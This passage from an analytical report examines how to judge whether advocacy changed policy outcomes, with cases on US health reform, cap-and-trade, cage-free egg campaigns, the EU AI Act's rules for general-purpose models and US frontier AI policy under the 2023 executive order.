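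Some specific claims about HCAN's influence look weaker on inspection. HCAN decided early on to cast health insurers as the villain. The White House disagreed at first, then took up the same theme in 2009. Chris Jennings, who advised the White House on health reform, told Soskis that HCAN had helped push it to adopt the theme, but that it would have done so anyway. The White House's private polls had shown how much the public disliked insurers. Jennings was still grateful for the personal stories that HCAN found for politicians to use. His testimony is unusually useful because he separated HCAN's influence on the decision from what the White House would have done otherwise.

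HCAN also rallied progressives around a "public option", a government-run plan that would compete with private insurance. Several observers believed this kept the left from splitting as it had during the failed reform of the 1990s. However, the leading Democratic candidates had put versions of the idea into their plans in early 2007, before HCAN existed, and another advocate, Roger Hickey, had been promoting it to them. When it became clear that the public option could not pass the Senate, HCAN dropped it and kept pressing for the bill. Its admirers credit it with both uniting progressives behind the idea and persuading them to let go of it, which makes the claim hard to test.

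The state groups might have campaigned without HCAN's money. Richard Kirsch, who ran HCAN, replied that their other funding was too small to sustain a national campaign. Soskis found this persuasive but had not checked it. He suggested choosing a few groups at random and comparing their earlier funding with what HCAN gave them. The groups' own reports would not be enough to answer this question, because HCAN paid them for specific results, such as phone calls to Congress and press coverage. Its Pennsylvania director, Marc Stier, wrote that this led people on all sides to exaggerate.

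Atlantic's founder, Chuck Feeney, also had doubts, and at a board meeting in July 2010 he asked whether anyone could tell if the foundation had affected the law. According to his biographer, whom Soskis cites, the chairman answered that the White House had been saying HCAN's work made a huge difference. This was weak evidence because the White House was HCAN's ally.

### The cap-and-trade comparison

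The campaign for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions failed in the same months. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt list its advantages: more than a decade of work, a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, well-funded environmental groups that agreed on a single policy, and substantial support from big business. They consider it more typical than health reform, because most campaigns fail to achieve even their more modest goals.

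The political scientist Theda Skocpol, whose comparison Soskis discusses, attributes the different outcomes of the health and climate campaigns to preparation, whereas Teles and Schmitt suspect luck. Health reformers had paid for organisers in many congressional districts, including those of Democrats who already supported reform, and climate campaigners had not. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat that gave his party the votes to block legislation. HCAN and its allies dropped their most ambitious demands and pressed Democrats to pass reform, while the climate effort, in Skocpol's account, lost momentum.

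Her explanation is plausible, but the two bills differed in other ways. The Senate had already passed its health bill by the time Brown won, so the House could adopt that text. Climate campaigners still needed a first vote in the Senate. Comparing two cases can't separate the effect of HCAN's organisers from the effect of having already passed a bill in the Senate.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal groups have run many campaigns aimed at companies rather than governments. In 2015 and 2016, McDonald's and many other American food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, mostly by 2025. An analyst can estimate fairly easily how many hens a promise covers. Estimating what the companies would have done without the campaigns is harder, because they also faced pressure to switch from customers, competitors and new laws. Voters in Massachusetts (2016) and California (2018) approved bans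 on selling eggs from caged hens, and animal groups had campaigned for those bans too.

Evaluators usually assume that a campaign brought the change forward by some number of years, as LEEP did with lead paint in Malawi. Suppose a company's eggs come from a million hens, it has a 60% chance of keeping its promise, and it would have switched ten years later without the campaign. The campaign then spares an expected six million hen-years in cages, or 1.8 million if the company would have switched after three years. If the ten-year average already includes some companies that would have switched at once, also subtracting a share of promises for those companies would discount for them twice.

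Corporate campaigns offer better evidence on timing than most lobbying does. If a company refuses for months and then gives in a few days after protests begin, the protests probably caused the change. A company that makes the same promise after all its competitors have done so may have needed no campaign. Comparing targeted companies with others can overstate a campaign's effect, because campaigners pick targets they expect to give in. It can also understate the effect, because companies that see a competitor suffer may change their policies before anyone targets them.

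### Trained judgment or a formula

Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft because politics is disorderly. They think evaluators should work like intelligence analysts, who weigh sources they know to be biased and learn something even from false statements. They advise funders to spread their money over many different bets and to judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. They also advise judging advocates instead of campaigns, by asking whether an organisation adapts when its tactics stop working, attracts talented people, and is listened to by others in the field. Its peers know the most about this, although rivals may be too harsh and friends too generous.

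This makes sense if luck decides most individual campaigns. In *A shield not a sword*, a later Firetail interview, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need to be prepared, but chance mostly determines when they win, so people read too much into a victory.

But judgment needs training, and politics is hard to learn from. The consultancy Redstone Strategy Group replied to Teles and Schmitt, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He found that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are fairly regular and they get long practice at learning the regularities, as chess players do. A funder may wait ten years for a law and never find out what would have happened without the grant. Judging a portfolio doesn't remove this difficulty. Teles and Schmitt want to know whether a funder's returns are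 above average, but a funder would look excellent if all its grants went to campaigns that would have won anyway, and an advocate's reputation may rest on the same sort of wins.

Redstone proposed scoring each campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, grouped by stage:

| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Agenda | 1. Working institutions; 2. an open policy window; 3. a feasible solution |
| Adoption | 4. A flexible plan; 5. strong leaders; 6. influential allies; 7. public support; 8. powerful champions among decision-makers |
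| Implementation | 9. An institution willing and able to carry out the policy |

The formula averages the scores within each stage to get that stage's chance of success, then multiplies across the stages:

chance of success = average of 1–3 × average of 4–8 × condition 9

The evaluator leaves out any stage the campaign has already completed. Advocates can usually improve conditions 3 to 8 in the near term, but the other three are mostly outside their control. The evaluator scores everything twice, with and without the campaign, and the difference is the campaign's contribution.

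Redstone lets users adapt the details. Suppose a score of 1 means 0%, a score of 5 means 100%, and the others are evenly spaced. If the agenda conditions average 75%, the adoption conditions average 25%, and implementation scores 75%, multiplying the three gives a 14% chance of success. A campaign that raises the adoption average to 70% raises the chance of success to 39%, so its contribution is 25 percentage points.

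The Hewlett Foundation used the approach to choose where to fund advocacy for clean electricity, comparing ten American states and one region. In the top-ranked state, interviews with experts suggested a 90% chance that the renewable energy requirement would rise if Hewlett funded broad-based advocacy, and a contribution of 50%. Redstone defines contribution as a difference in percentage points, so the chance was 90% with the funding (P₁) and 40% without it (P₀). If the requirement went up, the chance that the advocacy was decisive would be five in nine. A second effort in the same state, aimed at the rules on a utility's energy mix, had a 70% chance of success and a contribution of 25%.

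Fifty percentage points is ten times the starting figure for one group drawn from the experiments. A whole coalition should achieve more than a single lobbyist, and Hewlett was looking for the best of many opportunities, so the number is not absurd, but it is a forecast based on expert opinion. If the state had an 80% chance without the grants, the contribution would have been 10 points and the return a fifth as large. A victory would be unsurprising under either assumption. Hewlett could check its 90% forecasts over the years by seeing whether about nine in ten such campaigns won, but it has no similar way to check the estimated 40% chance of winning without the grants.

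Redstone multiplies scores across stages because strength in one area can't always make up for weakness in another, but it averages scores within a stage, where the same is true. If a bill has no champion among decision-makers, condition 8 scores zero, but with the other four adoption conditions at 75% the average is still 60%. A legislator might put the bill's real chance near zero. Redstone also describes one set of scores as conditions before the campaign, but other groups and events may change those conditions while the campaign is under way. During an effort to protect part of Wyoming from drilling, its main champion in the Senate died and high gas prices increased support for drilling. An evaluator who simply compared scores from before and after the campaign would have blamed the advocates for both.

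The formula is most useful for comparing options. If the experts are too optimistic about every state by a similar amount, the ranking may still be right even though the percentages are wrong. Writing down the scores also helps colleagues see where they disagree and can expose a gap in the plan. The Western Energy Project, which was trying to limit oil shale leasing, realised while tracking its scores that it had been trying to win over officials who had no authority to make the change. These uses don't depend on the final percentage being accurate, and Redstone warns of large margins of error.

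The Walton Family Foundation, also writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, wanted harder data than either side. It had helped fund a report on how American schools evaluate teachers, and when the education secretary cited the report in a speech, the foundation treated this as clear evidence of impact. For a later report, it counted press coverage and downloads. Anyone can verify these measures, but they show attention rather than influence on policy, and the secretary may already have wanted to change teacher evaluation.

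### Which campaigns get evaluated

Better evidence might have settled the dispute, but little existed. *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017), a review for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), found 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups, such as health campaigns. None was a theory-based impact evaluation of policy advocacy, which would measure effects and test the steps that were meant to produce them. The review recommended combining several methods. Evaluators have not settled on a common approach since. *Evaluating Advocacy for Developing, Adopting and Implementing Public Policy* (Cabaj, 2024) lists dozens of tools for Canadian grantees without recommending any over the others.

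The existing case studies are biased towards favourable results, because funders have more reason to study a famous victory than a failed bill, and they usually choose and pay the evaluator. Suppose a foundation backs 20 campaigns, each of which has a 25% chance of winning whether or not it gets the grant. About five will win. If the foundation evaluates only those five, and each evaluator looks for ways in which the campaign helped, it could receive five favourable reports even though the grants had no effect on the outcomes.

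Atlantic's record is better, but it still shows the problem. Atlantic hired the HCAN evaluators before it knew the result, and it published a summary of a less flattering evaluation, The Atlantic Philanthropies' *The Campaign for Better Care*, which found that the campaign's resources were still too limited for its task. It also hired Patton again to review its wider work against the death penalty, which cost about $60 million between 2004 and 2016. In *Creating Momentum*, Patton and Sherwood called that money "a contributing factor" in the growing momentum for abolition. That description would fit almost any large grant to a cause that is making progress.

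A favourable evaluation is weaker evidence of impact the more often evaluators also give one to campaigns that made no difference. Suppose that one winning campaign in eight was decisive, and that evaluators report a significant contribution for 90% of those. If they also report one for 60% of the other winners, a favourable report raises the chance that a campaign was decisive from 12.5% to only 18%. If they report one for just 10% of the other winners, the chance rises to 56%. Funders could find out which percentage is closer to the real one by giving evaluators a mixture of campaigns, including some that the funders privately believe were irrelevant. More simply, they could choose campaigns for evaluation at random, as Oxfam GB did with its mature projects, and publish the reports on losing campaigns.

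## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 requires companies that offer such models to document them and respect copyright. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or biological threats. Safety advocates wanted such rules, but so did others. The record of how these rules developed is unusually good because EU institutions circulate dated drafts, many of which later became public.

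After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position. They then settle their differences, with the Commission's help, in closed meetings called trilogues. Governments take six-month turns holding the Council's presidency, which drafts the Council's texts.

### From exemption to duties, 2021–2022

The Commission's proposal set duties according to an AI system's purpose. A system that screened job applicants faced strict rules, and a spam filter did not. A model without a particular purpose did not fit this scheme.

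The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, during the Commission's public consultation. Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy, recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that FLI and others warned the Commission that the proposal had no way of handling general-purpose AI. FLI also had other priorities, and the list of top recommendations in its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) starts with a ban on harmful manipulation and a duty to consider AI's social impact.

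Governments were also commenting on the draft. Belgium pointed out in remarks to the Council of the EU that AI systems can be repurposed for many uses. Slovenia, which held the presidency, drew on written contributions from 18 governments for its first compromise text, according to a Council progress report.

That text went against what FLI wanted. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the new wording, under which placing a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself trigger any duties. The duties would instead fall on a company that used the system for a regulated purpose. Uuk describes the Slovenian text as the first move towards separate treatment for general-purpose AI, though it separated general-purpose AI only to exempt the companies that made it.

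France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), a French draft of 13 May, required makers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation for ten years and help the companies that built on their systems to comply. Makers could assess their own compliance. The draft exempted small and medium-sized firms, and makers that had ruled out high-risk uses in good faith. France said the change was mainly meant to divide responsibility more fairly between the companies that make AI systems and those that build on them.

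FLI published its own proposals that month. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2022) noted that several governments had already commented on the Slovenian article, that France was considering moving it to Article 4a, and that committees in Parliament had suggested amendments. In another paper, the Future of Life Institute (2022) asked for duties both before and after a general-purpose system went on sale, because a flaw in the system could spread to every product built on it. FLI also had allies outside AI safety. Kris Shrishak, who worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, joined Uuk in calling for such rules in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022).

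Large companies lobbied hard against the French draft. *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王, 2025), a Peking University undergraduate thesis on how the rules developed, traces their submissions. In July 2022, Google told the Commission that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. The US government argued similarly in October. In November, 23 companies and research organisations, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to delete the section on general-purpose AI. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft saw "no need" for it.

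The companies failed to get the section deleted, but they won a delay, because the Czech presidency left the Commission to work out the detailed requirements after the Act became law. The Council adopted this text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore places the Council's proposal just after the launch. But the presidency had circulated the text on 25 November, five days before the launch, and its main elements dated from September.

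### ChatGPT and Parliament's position

Members of Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the debate much more urgent. In December they set the subject aside to deal with separately. In February, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) concluded that corporate lobbying had achieved its aims because both Parliament and the Council had postponed the question.

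This judgement was premature. By mid-March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators had proposed duties for general-purpose AI. Later that month, FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. The letter came too late to prompt the negotiators' first proposal, but it may have helped them win support for stricter rules in the following months.

Companies were lobbying Parliament intensely at the time. 王 counts 67 registered meetings about the Act with members of Parliament in March 2023 alone, including seven with the US Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but withdrew the remark two days later.

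On 14 June Parliament adopted a stricter position than the Council's. It imposed duties on all "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their makers would have to test for risks and reduce them, control the quality of training data and write extensive documentation. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose their use of copyrighted training data, as rights holders wanted. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) includes an account from an adviser to one MEP, who explained that Parliament wanted to deal with problems such as language bias before they reached other companies' products.

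For the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute (2023) recommended that outside bodies assess general-purpose systems and that the EU set up an AI Office. The Future Society, another AI governance nonprofit, was also talking to officials in Brussels.

### The resistance of November 2023

Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU during the final negotiations. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October, set out a possible compromise with three groups of duties. All foundation models would need documentation and evaluation. "Very capable" models would also need regular red-teaming, in which outside testers vetted by a new AI Office would try to make a model misbehave. Their makers would have to assess systemic risks, and independent auditors would check compliance. Similar duties would apply to systems with at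 least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

The presidency suggested identifying very capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, a measure it attributed to "very recent research". Four days earlier, according to 王, Microsoft had also recommended using computation to separate advanced models from ordinary ones.

On 9 November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. They proposed a code of conduct instead, along with "model cards", short documents in which companies describe their own models. Two young AI companies, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had been lobbying their governments. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Cédric O, a former French minister who worked at Mistral, had helped start an open letter against the Act that 150 European companies signed. Aleph Alpha met members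 of the German government 12 times between June and November.

The Future of Life Institute responded with *Protect the EU AI Act*, which called for mandatory internal and external testing of models. It cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 smaller businesses and objected to leaving the burden on companies that build products from other firms' models. Smaller firms were therefore on both sides, since those that made models wanted fewer duties on model makers and those that only used them wanted more.

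The Commission drafted a new compromise. In a second Council of the EU note, dated 28 November, the presidency asked governments to accept stricter duties for models with systemic risk, including any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or used by at least 10,000 registered businesses. The duties no longer included red-teaming by outsiders. Even so, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's approach. A later draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal", which is further evidence that the Commission was writing much of the text.

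Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks. They lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which brought more models into the stricter tier. Makers of those models would have to evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Makers of open-source models without systemic risk got lighter duties. The deal kept the requirement for a public summary of training content, which rights holders wanted.

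Whether the deal was a victory for safety advocates depends on what it is compared with. It was weaker than Parliament's position but much stronger than the Council's 2022 text or the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. FLI had asked for mandatory external testing and did not get it.

### The code of practice

The Act left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which companies could follow to show they were complying. The Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 people took part, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

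CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, by Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as an adviser in Parliament, describes participants with different aims: groups concerned with extreme risks, consumer and human-rights groups, rights holders and several kinds of company. The groups concerned with extreme risks wanted external assessors to examine the riskiest models before release. Industry called this unworkable and said it went beyond the Act. In the second draft, companies needed outside assessors only in limited cases. But the same draft had them review their safety plans every six months instead of every year, and it included more detailed questions about training data, which was a gain for rights holders.

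Companies kept pressing for changes. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The drafters held workshops that only model makers could attend.

The third draft, in March 2025, was a setback for human-rights groups because it made it optional for companies to consider risks to democracy and fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested that they had never intended this (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*).

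The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, with a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. More than 20 companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules in 2026, but the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models was still due to begin that August.

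### What the witnesses can establish

According to his biography, Uuk "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. He knew the work first-hand, but also had an interest in a favourable account of it. This modest claim could be true even if the provisions would have passed without him. In his article, which is mainly a defence of the Act, he does not attribute any particular clause to FLI.

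An Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, thought that FLI and The Future Society had complemented each other. In their view, FLI was willing to start public arguments, including with its pause letter, which gave officials context that made The Future Society's conversations with them more productive. The staff member had spoken to about a dozen people working on AI policy in Europe, so the view is informed, but it may reflect what the groups and their allies believed. The staff member also did not identify any decision that changed. If the two groups did need each other, their contributions overlap and cannot be estimated separately and then added.

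Gstrein and colleagues have less reason to take sides, but they set out to explain the law, not to apportion credit. They write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, which is compatible with the Council having already written rules for such systems. They also mention FLI's recommendation that the definition of general-purpose AI should include foundation models. The final Act does use a single category, but this is weak evidence of FLI's influence, because 王 interprets the same change as a defeat for Parliament, which had wanted special rules for foundation models.

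王 argues in a thesis that Europe's smaller AI companies did more than the large American ones to weaken the rules in late 2023. Parliament had resisted the American companies, and the rules were weakened after Mistral and Aleph Alpha won over their governments. The timing fits, particularly for external red-teaming, which was in the presidency's October note but not its November one. But before the three governments announced their opposition, Spain had already proposed limiting the heaviest duties to a few models and widely used systems. The governments may also have needed little persuasion to protect national companies.

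The thesis found few records of American companies meeting national governments, and infers that these companies had less access than Mistral and Aleph Alpha. This inference is weak because nobody publishes comprehensive data on the lobbying of governments in the Council. The thesis also gives the computation threshold in operations per second, when it is a total number of operations. These problems don't affect its dated list of drafts, which is more useful than its conclusion about who was responsible.

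### Whether any rules would exist

The Council's 2022 texts are the best evidence that the EU would have regulated general-purpose models even without safety advocates. France proposed binding duties six months before ChatGPT's release. The Czech presidency then kept a weaker version despite opposition from Google, Microsoft and the US government. After ChatGPT, Parliament had strong reasons of its own to act.

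Safety advocates could still have led France to change course. FLI's August 2021 warning came before both the Slovenian and French texts, so the claim passes a basic hoop test. But FLI's May 2022 paper shows that governments were already discussing the subject and that FLI knew which article France might use, so at least some of FLI's requests that month may have followed France's plans. France's reasoning about sharing responsibility also fits the interests of companies that build on other firms' models, although FLI made a similar argument.

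Under the earlier starting figures, one group's work is decisive in about one in eight of its wins. Suppose the chance of finding that governments were already engaged and that France gave this explanation is 30% if safety advocates were decisive, and 80% if they were not. By this rough calculation, the evidence lowers the probability that they were decisive from 12.5% to about 5%.

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in November 2023 and could have blocked them even after the Council had agreed to some, which adds some uncertainty. But Parliament and the Commission were pushing for binding rules, and all three institutions wanted to finish the Act before the 2024 European elections. It is about 95% likely that some binding rules for general-purpose models would exist without the safety advocates' work. Their warnings may have made the rules somewhat stronger.

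The governments' written comments on the Slovenian text and an interview with the French official who drafted the reply could change this judgement. The 95% would be much too high if no government had asked for duties on model makers and the official said the idea came from FLI. It would be slightly too low if several governments had asked for such duties before meeting any safety group.

### Whether there would be a separate tier for systemic risk

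Safety advocates can more plausibly claim credit for the stricter tier. Neither the Council's 2022 text nor Parliament's position singled out the most capable models in this way. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency expressed concern about abilities that "may not yet be fully understood" and about risks to life, both of which safety researchers had been warning about for years. It also credited researchers with the idea of a threshold based on computation.

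However, negotiators had other reasons to create a tier. Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models, several governments wanted few or none, and strict rules for a small number of models were an obvious compromise. Microsoft preferred a threshold to strict rules for everyone. The EU also had a recent precedent, the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users. The presidency used the same number for widely used AI systems. Without the work on dangerous capabilities, the EU might have created a tier based only on the number of users.

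That tier would have covered popular chatbots, but it could have missed a dangerous model that few people used. Advocates and researchers may therefore have had more effect on how the Act identifies risky models than on whether it has a stricter tier. The number of operations is weaker evidence of their influence, because the presidency's November threshold of 10²⁶ matched the one in the US executive order of 30 October, and the drafters may have copied it.

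Safety advocates also defended the tier in November, when it was most at risk. FLI's arguments may have helped the tier's supporters, but Parliament had already taken a firm position and the Commission was writing compromises. No public document shows that an advocate changed a negotiator's mind.

There is perhaps a 75% chance that the Act would have some stricter tier even without safety advocates and researchers, and a 60% chance that it would have one based on models' capabilities. Both figures could easily be wrong by 15 points. The remaining 25% or 40% is the chance that advocates and researchers made the difference, and many people share the credit for that. Nothing in the record justifies giving FLI or The Future Society a particular share, and the chance that either one alone was decisive is probably below 10%.

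The best evidence would be earlier drafts of the passage on "very capable" models in the October note, along with the sources used to write it. The most useful witness would be the official who wrote the passage. If the drafts and sources showed that officials had planned to classify models only by their number of users until a safety group sent them a paper on computation, the estimate for a capability-based tier should fall to 30% or less. If they showed that officials took the idea from Microsoft, the estimate should rise to perhaps 80%, but no higher, because Microsoft might have taken it from safety researchers.

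### Whether the code would have a safety chapter

Once the Act had a tier for models with systemic risks, the code of practice was almost certain to address those risks. The presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 already required codes of practice to cover the identification, assessment and management of systemic risks. The Act also let the Commission set rules itself if nobody finished an adequate code in time. Companies that wanted a code without a safety chapter would have had to persuade the Commission to omit much of what the code was meant to cover.

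Many developers had already accepted similar practices. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) points out that many leading developers had made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit and published safety plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged that the code largely matched what its members did. Caroli and Uuk were arguing against a delay and had reason to make compliance sound easy, but xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter supports their point.

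Given the tier, the code had about a 95% chance of including some safety chapter even without advocates' work on the code. If advocates had been absent from the start, the chance would have been about 71% (0.75 × 0.95), because the tier itself might not have existed. Nearly all the credit advocates get for the chapter therefore comes from their work on the tier.

Advocates had more opportunity to influence what the chapter required. They pressed for external assessment and partly lost that argument in the second draft. They may have prevented a larger retreat, but the appointed experts might have resisted one without their pressure. It is also unclear why the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights but not other systemic risks. Safety groups may have argued more effectively than human-rights groups, or companies may have objected less to tests they were already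 running.

The AI Office's file of comments on each draft, with the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting them, would help to show what safety groups changed. Interviewing the experts who led the safety chapter could establish what they would have written without those comments. The estimate of whether the chapter would have existed without safety groups would change only if the file contained something more surprising, such as evidence that the Commission had planned to limit the code to documentation and copyright and dropped that plan after safety groups objected.

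## US federal policy on frontier AI, 2023–2026

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Federal policy has come instead from executive orders, export rules and voluntary agreements with companies. Officials draft most of these in private, so evidence about who influenced the policies comes largely from leaks, interviews and political opponents.

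### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4 required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. It also dealt with synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

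That December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the report in a 2024 letter to RAND. According to the letter, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had said days before the signing that RAND helped with the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The accounts differ about how much RAND wrote, but RAND's own statements establish that it contributed.

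Cruz added that the order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. The official was Jeff Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before the signing. Comparing the order with the recommendations of Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, shows a looser match:

| Alstott's recommendation | What Section 4 of the order did |
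|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, must report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Required reports on very large clusters, and planned reporting and identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
| Developers of powerful models, such as those trained with over 10²⁶ operations, must protect them from theft | Required developers above the same threshold to report their security measures, but set no standard |
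| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Required developers to report their test results, with no independent assessment or power to stop a release |
| Companies and government share safety problems in a legal safe harbour | Created no safe harbour |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check their customers | Encouraged customer checks, and told research agencies to make grant recipients buy from participating sellers |
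| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Encouraged screening through the same arrangement, with no set length |

The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none in full. Even where it required the same kind of report, the details differed. For example, it set the threshold for reporting a computing cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10¹⁵, so a cluster needed about 100,000 H100s to qualify, ten times Alstott's figure.

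The best textual evidence of RAND's influence is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. But Alstott described that number as several times more than any existing system had used, so an official who wanted to exempt existing models and preferred a round power of ten could have chosen it independently. RAND may also have taken the number from a White House draft it was helping with, since the testimony came so late in the process.

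Much of the work in Section 4 of the executive order was already under way before the order was issued. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their models for biological and cyber risks, with help from outside experts, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House announced at the same time, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it was developing an executive order. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological threats, told VentureBeat that the commitments had also covered protecting models from theft. The order told officials to draw on existing government guidance for synthetic DNA.

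However, RAND's ideas were circulating in Washington before July. In April Alstott emailed a proposal to license advanced AI systems and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). The order did not include licensing, but this is only weak evidence against RAND's influence, because a president would probably need Congress to create a licensing system.

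The July commitments were voluntary, and the order's main addition was to make reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The person who suggested using this law may have had more impact than the person who supplied the threshold. Alstott's testimony does not mention the law, and Cruz's letter does not identify who suggested it.

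The White House would almost certainly have issued some executive order on AI without RAND. It is less certain whether RAND was decisive for at least one provision in Section 4. Suppose the chance of finding both that a group supplied drafts and that its ideas resemble the result is 60% if the group was decisive and 15% if it was not. These findings then raise the probability that RAND was decisive from the starting estimate of one in eight to about 36%. The evidence is therefore strong that RAND contributed, but moderate that it changed the outcome. The estimate should rise to perhaps 60% if a dated RAND draft turns out to have contained the compulsory reporting duty before any White House draft did. It should fall below 10% if White House staff turn out to have written the duty in August and sent it to RAND for comment.

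### Fellows and officials

RAND had unusually good access to the White House because its leaders had recently worked there. Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He then led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that Congress published for a hearing. Alstott had worked on the same subjects at the White House.

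While in government, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement, which relied on a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Critics see a conflict of interest because CSET had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donors were also early investors in Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the foundation did not pay for his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

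The Horizon fellowships place people in government more systematically. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. The same Politico article reported that by October 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies.

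Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or choose their congressional offices. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it did not expect any particular worldview. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy, and Senator Todd Young's said the fellow in his office had little involvement in AI. Politicians seldom admit that junior staff decide policy, so these denials are weak evidence, but critics offered no example of a vote or clause that a fellow had changed.

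Blumenthal's licensing plan shows how hard it would be to establish such an example. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly urged Congress to license advanced AI. RAND was promoting licensing too. The senator could have taken the idea from any of them, and Congress never passed a licensing law. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing, so the companies and donors that critics describe as one network did not all want the same law.

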